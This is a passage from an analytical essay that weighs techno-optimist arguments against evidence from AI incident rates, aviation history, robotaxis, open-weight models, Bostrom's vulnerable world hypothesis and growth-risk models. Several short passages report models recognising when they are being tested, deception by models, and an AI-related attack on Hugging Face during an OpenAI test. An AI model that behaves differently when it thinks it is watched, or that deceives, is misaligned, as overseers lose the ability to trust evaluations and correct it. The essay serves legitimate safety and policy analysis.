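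None of these laws requires companies to publish their incident reports. From 2027, California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised yearly summary. EU companies send reports to different authorities depending on the type of system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

The laws also don't require companies to report how much people used the system alongside each incident. The EU requires providers to monitor their products after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Even a regulator that received every report therefore couldn't calculate a rate. California's road regulators, by contrast, collect both collisions and mileage for driverless test cars.

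Very high thresholds also slow down learning. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 26 percent. The warning signs at OpenAI in late May were far less serious than the attack that followed, but they were the company's best chance to prevent it. If companies had to report such events along with their number of agent runs, regulators could look for a trend before a disaster happened. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that a large developer can count its runs.

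## What the trend implies for techno-optimist arguments

Techno-optimists believe that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely restrain it. Many expect AI to become safer with use, as aircraft did, and conclude that companies should be free to deploy it widely. Some opponents point to the growing number of AI incidents. Others fear a disaster so large that nobody could learn from it.

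### The optimists' argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Past technologies became safer per use.
2. Trial and error, markets and liability made them safer.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. AI's benefits outweigh the harm that remains.
5. Governments should therefore not slow its wide deployment.

Few people defend all five steps in this form. The boldest version is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023). He writes that markets force sellers to learn or go out of business, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The ideas he opposes include "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which favours holding back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He does not discuss liability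 or failure rates.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, is more careful. *Draft for comment* calls safety "a part of progress, not something opposed to it", and cites improvements in cars, surgery and factories. But Crawford adds that safety is never automatic and people have to engineer for it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more qualified view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect that in many cases market forces will give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, but think "safety regulation should fill any gaps". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give resistance to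 driverless cars as an example.

### From a falling rate to more use

Many technologies became safer per use. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that American road deaths fell from 5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2025. But the list of successes partly reflects survivorship bias, because governments banned some technologies that did not become safe with experience, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

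Harm can also grow while the rate falls. Andreessen notes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago. But the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, and the population roughly tripled over that time. Even if emissions per person had fallen by a quarter, the total would have more than doubled.

The optimists can be right even if total harm grows. If each use of a product brings on average $10 of benefit and $2 of harm (invented figures), doubling its use doubles both the harm and the net gain. This calculation is less persuasive when the benefit and the harm fall on different people, as with a voice-cloning tool that scammers use. The average can also hide particular uses that do more harm than good.

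Whether to slow a product down depends on what the delay would achieve. Suppose that a company could halve the harm from a product by testing it for another year. The product would have 100 million uses a year, each with a benefit of $10 (all figures are invented):

| Harm per use without the extra testing | Net benefit lost during the delay | Harm prevented in each later year | Time to make up the loss |
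|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $800 million | $100 million | 8 years |
| $9 | $100 million | $450 million | about 3 months |

Both products could have a falling incident rate, yet the delay makes sense for only one. But if engineers can learn only from real use, the delay achieves nothing in either case, because it postpones the learning too. The case against slowing down therefore depends heavily on what made earlier technologies safer.

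Regulators can also restrict one use and leave the others alone. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, they kept running on city streets.

### What made earlier technologies safer?

In the early 1920s American aviation was almost unregulated. Pilots needed no licence, and nobody had to inspect their aircraft. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, reports that stunt flyers had 179 accidents in 1923, in which 85 people died. By the end of the decade there were about 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown.

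Aircraft manufacturers wanted federal safety standards, because few people would buy tickets while they associated flying with death. At the manufacturers' urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced pilot licences, aircraft certificates and air traffic rules. In the 1930s the accident rate was about a tenth of its earlier level.

The timing does not prove that the law caused the improvement. Aircraft also got better in those years, and part of the fall probably came from a change in the mix of flying, as airlines grew and stunt flying declined. Commercial interest pushed the industry towards safety, as Andreessen would expect, but the industry pursued it by asking for regulation.

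Later improvements relied on investigations that markets would have been unlikely to fund. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching for the wreck. They found that iced-up speed sensors had malfunctioned and that the pilots had mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. Regulators then required stall training for airline pilots worldwide, and Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft. Air France would have had little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly helped other airlines.

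Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar histories in the American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment industries. Companies competed by neglecting safety because workers and customers suffered the consequences. This competition ended when regulation shifted those consequences to the companies.

Driverless cars offer better evidence for market discipline. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the market leader, while Cruise and Uber were more careless and eventually left the business. They think safety was part of the reason. But four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its permit.

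Market discipline also requires customers to notice harm and blame the right product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. Some chatbot harms look more like those of social media. In Anthropic's study, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. With deepfake scams, developers can even gain customers by making a tool more harmful, because the scammer is the customer and wants a tool that deceives people well.

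A company also learns more from its own deployment than its competitors do. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software made it pull over after a collision. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov wants NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to be able to make every operator test for a dangerous fault found at one of them. The FAA already issues such orders to airlines.

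That power would do little about Waymo's recurring faults, such as driving into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides. The power would matter more for new operators, which could otherwise repeat Waymo's early mistakes.

### Open models and deliberate misuse

Waymo can update its whole fleet remotely, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot update the copies people already have. A safer version therefore protects only the people who switch to it, and attackers have a good reason to keep the old one.

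Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot prevent most misuse even when they keep control of a model, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings, secure software and staff training. AI can help with these defences, as when Google used language models to find security flaws in open-source software.

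On this view, experience can still reduce harm from misuse, but potential victims have to do most of the learning. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 partly support this. Britain's cybersecurity agency said effective defences existed, but breach reports in Japan still rose steeply.

Slow adaptation by defenders is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect organisations to take decades to adapt their work to a new technology, which makes sudden economic disruption less likely. But hospitals and small businesses may be just as slow to adopt new defences, while a few criminals can change their methods in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor do propose that governments give defenders incentives to adopt AI, which would help defenders catch up if it worked quickly enough.

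### Do the benefits outweigh the harm?

Incident databases record harm but not the harm that AI prevents. Abraham and colleagues note that this leaves governments, companies and the public without a way to weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

Driverless taxis come closest to having the necessary figures. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. In the spring of 2026 the cars drove about 50 million miles a quarter. By Waymo's estimate, if people had driven instead at that pace for a year, there would have been roughly 620 more injury crashes. Critics who count only Waymo's crashes overlook this harm from stopping the service.

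The figures do not yet show that Waymo saves lives. Bauranov reports two deaths in 200 million Waymo miles up to February 2026. The American average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles would give about 2.2 over that distance, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the possible benefit is also still to come, since Waymo's cars had driven less than 0.3 billion miles in total by June 2026, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion a year.

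In most other fields, nobody has compared AI's error rate with that of whatever people would otherwise have used. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 percent of conversations. It reduces harm if its users would otherwise have relied on a website that is dangerously wrong 3 percent of the time, but increases harm tenfold if they would otherwise have called a nurse who makes such mistakes 0.1 percent of the time. An incident database would look the same in both cases.

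Andreessen goes much further than this evidence allows. He says that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder." By the same reasoning, a company that releases a harmful product too early would be responsible for the resulting deaths. A government has to estimate how many deaths delay would cause and how many early release would cause, and both numbers will differ from one use of AI to another.

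### Do rising counts show rising danger?

More use or more reporting raises the number of recorded AI incidents, so a rising count does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, though opponents of rapid deployment sometimes treat it as proof. In 2025 the AI Incident Database's count grew steeply, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident in McKinsey's survey stayed flat.

The argument for slowing AI down is stronger when it is based on total harm instead of harm per use. Victims, hospitals and courts have to deal with every case, however small a share of all use it represents. There is good evidence that some totals have grown, including injury crashes involving Waymo cars and court decisions about invented citations. But total harm can't show that governments should slow AI down without an estimate of the benefits, which optimists also need to make their case.

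Both sides should apply the same standard to falling counts as to rising ones. Someone who dismisses the AIID's growth as a reporting artifact cannot then cite the recent drop in recorded court cases as proof that chatbots became more reliable, because Charlotin's database was still adding cases for those months.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that does not depend on incident counts. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck rather than careful policy.

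Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the present situation semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no dependable mechanism solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

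He distinguishes four ways in which this could happen:

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
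| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A low incident rate offers little protection against some catastrophic risks. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63 percent. With 100 million such people, there would be about 100 attempts a year.

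Past experience is also limited evidence about new inventions. A thousand safe inventions would put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the chance that the next one is a black ball, but only if the next one resembles them, and an invention that gives people much more destructive power does not.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation "at some point", so no number of safe years could refute it. It also doesn't identify which technology would cause the devastation, so someone could accept it and still think AI is safe. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

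He also does not want to stop invention, because he thinks a general halt is unrealistic and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He looks instead at much stronger policing and global governance, which carry their own dangers. Cirkovic replies that preventing totalitarianism should have extra priority, partly because more surveillance could radicalise more people. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

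### When the first error is catastrophic

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Bostrom illustrates this with two calculations by nuclear scientists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Scientists could learn from the 1954 mistake, but nobody would have survived a similar mistake about the atmosphere.

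Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI systems have to earn trust in small tasks before anyone gives them important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its users' or developer's intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. By this they mean the true risk may be zero, and research could help find out whether it is.

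The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives each side some support. Smaller failures came before it, but OpenAI did not learn from them in time. The attack also happened during a test, not in a product customers were using. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deployment, so this is evidence against part of their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume in their reply that behaviour in low-stakes trials is a good guide to later behaviour. This assumption has become weaker as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 have begun to identify situations as possible tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by models as an engineering problem that better AI can help detect. If they are right, developers should find it easier over time to predict real behaviour from tests, but Anthropic reports that this became harder with its latest model.

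### Could faster progress lower the risk?

Some economists argue that slowing technological progress can be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the premise that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. A world with nuclear weapons, for example, faces some risk every year. Faster progress could bring protective technologies sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on safety.

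The model separates two kinds of danger. State risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology and accumulates with time. Transition risk comes from the experiments needed to reach the next level. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business publication 2PM, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk unless haste makes each one more dangerous.

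A simplified example shows how the two pull against each other. Suppose that at the current speed of progress, state risk adds up to 4 percent over a dangerous period and transition risk to 1 percent. Doubling the speed halves the length of the period, and so halves the state risk. Suppose also that haste quadruples the yearly transition risk. Because the period is half as long, transition risk then doubles overall (the figures are invented, and adding small risks is an approximation):

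| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Current | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Double | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Four times | 1% | 4% | 5% |

Here doubling the speed is the safest choice. But if transition risk at the current speed were 16 percent instead of 1 percent, total risk would be lowest at half the current speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the lowest-risk speed is typically above zero and may be high, which is an argument against stagnation but not for maximum speed.

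The model also depends on governments responding well. In its earlier version, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), people value extra consumption less and have more to lose as they become richer, so they pay for more safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Acceleration can still raise cumulative risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds enough danger. In the original 2020 version, Aschenbrenner accepted that faster growth raises risk at first and that, under some conditions, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

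The link between wealth and spending on safety is open to dispute. *Summary*, an account of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, reports that he found the Kuznets-curve argument unconvincing. In the United States, Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled in 2025, while NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff, according to Bauranov. One year of staff losses at one agency can't refute a model of long-run growth, but it shows that oversight doesn't automatically grow with technology.

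The model concerns the speed of technology in general, so applying it to AI requires assuming that AI won't speed up dangerous abilities more than protective ones. It could. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, cites AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power helps people build unsafe advanced AI more than safe AI. If so, slower growth would reduce this risk, even if faster growth reduced others.

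### What would count against each side

Several of these claims make predictions that people could check:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Wide use makes AI safer | Harm per use rises for the same product and the same tasks, or repaired faults return as often per encounter as before |
| Markets give companies enough reason to be safe | Where regulation is weak, companies with worse safety records gain customers |
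| The benefits outweigh the harm | Controlled comparisons find people worse off with AI than with what they would otherwise have used |
| Defenders can adapt to misuse | Breaches per organisation keep rising after most organisations have adopted the recommended defences |
| Rising counts show rising danger | Random samples of ordinary use show harm per use falling while the count of incidents grows |
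| Open access to powerful AI will let small groups cause mass destruction | Attacks cause no more damage as freely available models become much more capable |
| The first serious error could be catastrophic | Severe failures regularly follow smaller ones of the same kind, and developers catch the smaller ones in time |

Data on incident rates could settle disputes about common harms within a few years, but would settle much less about catastrophes. A long record of harmless failures would make it more likely that warning signs precede a catastrophe, but could not rule out one without warning. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the pessimists, but it would come too late to be of much use.
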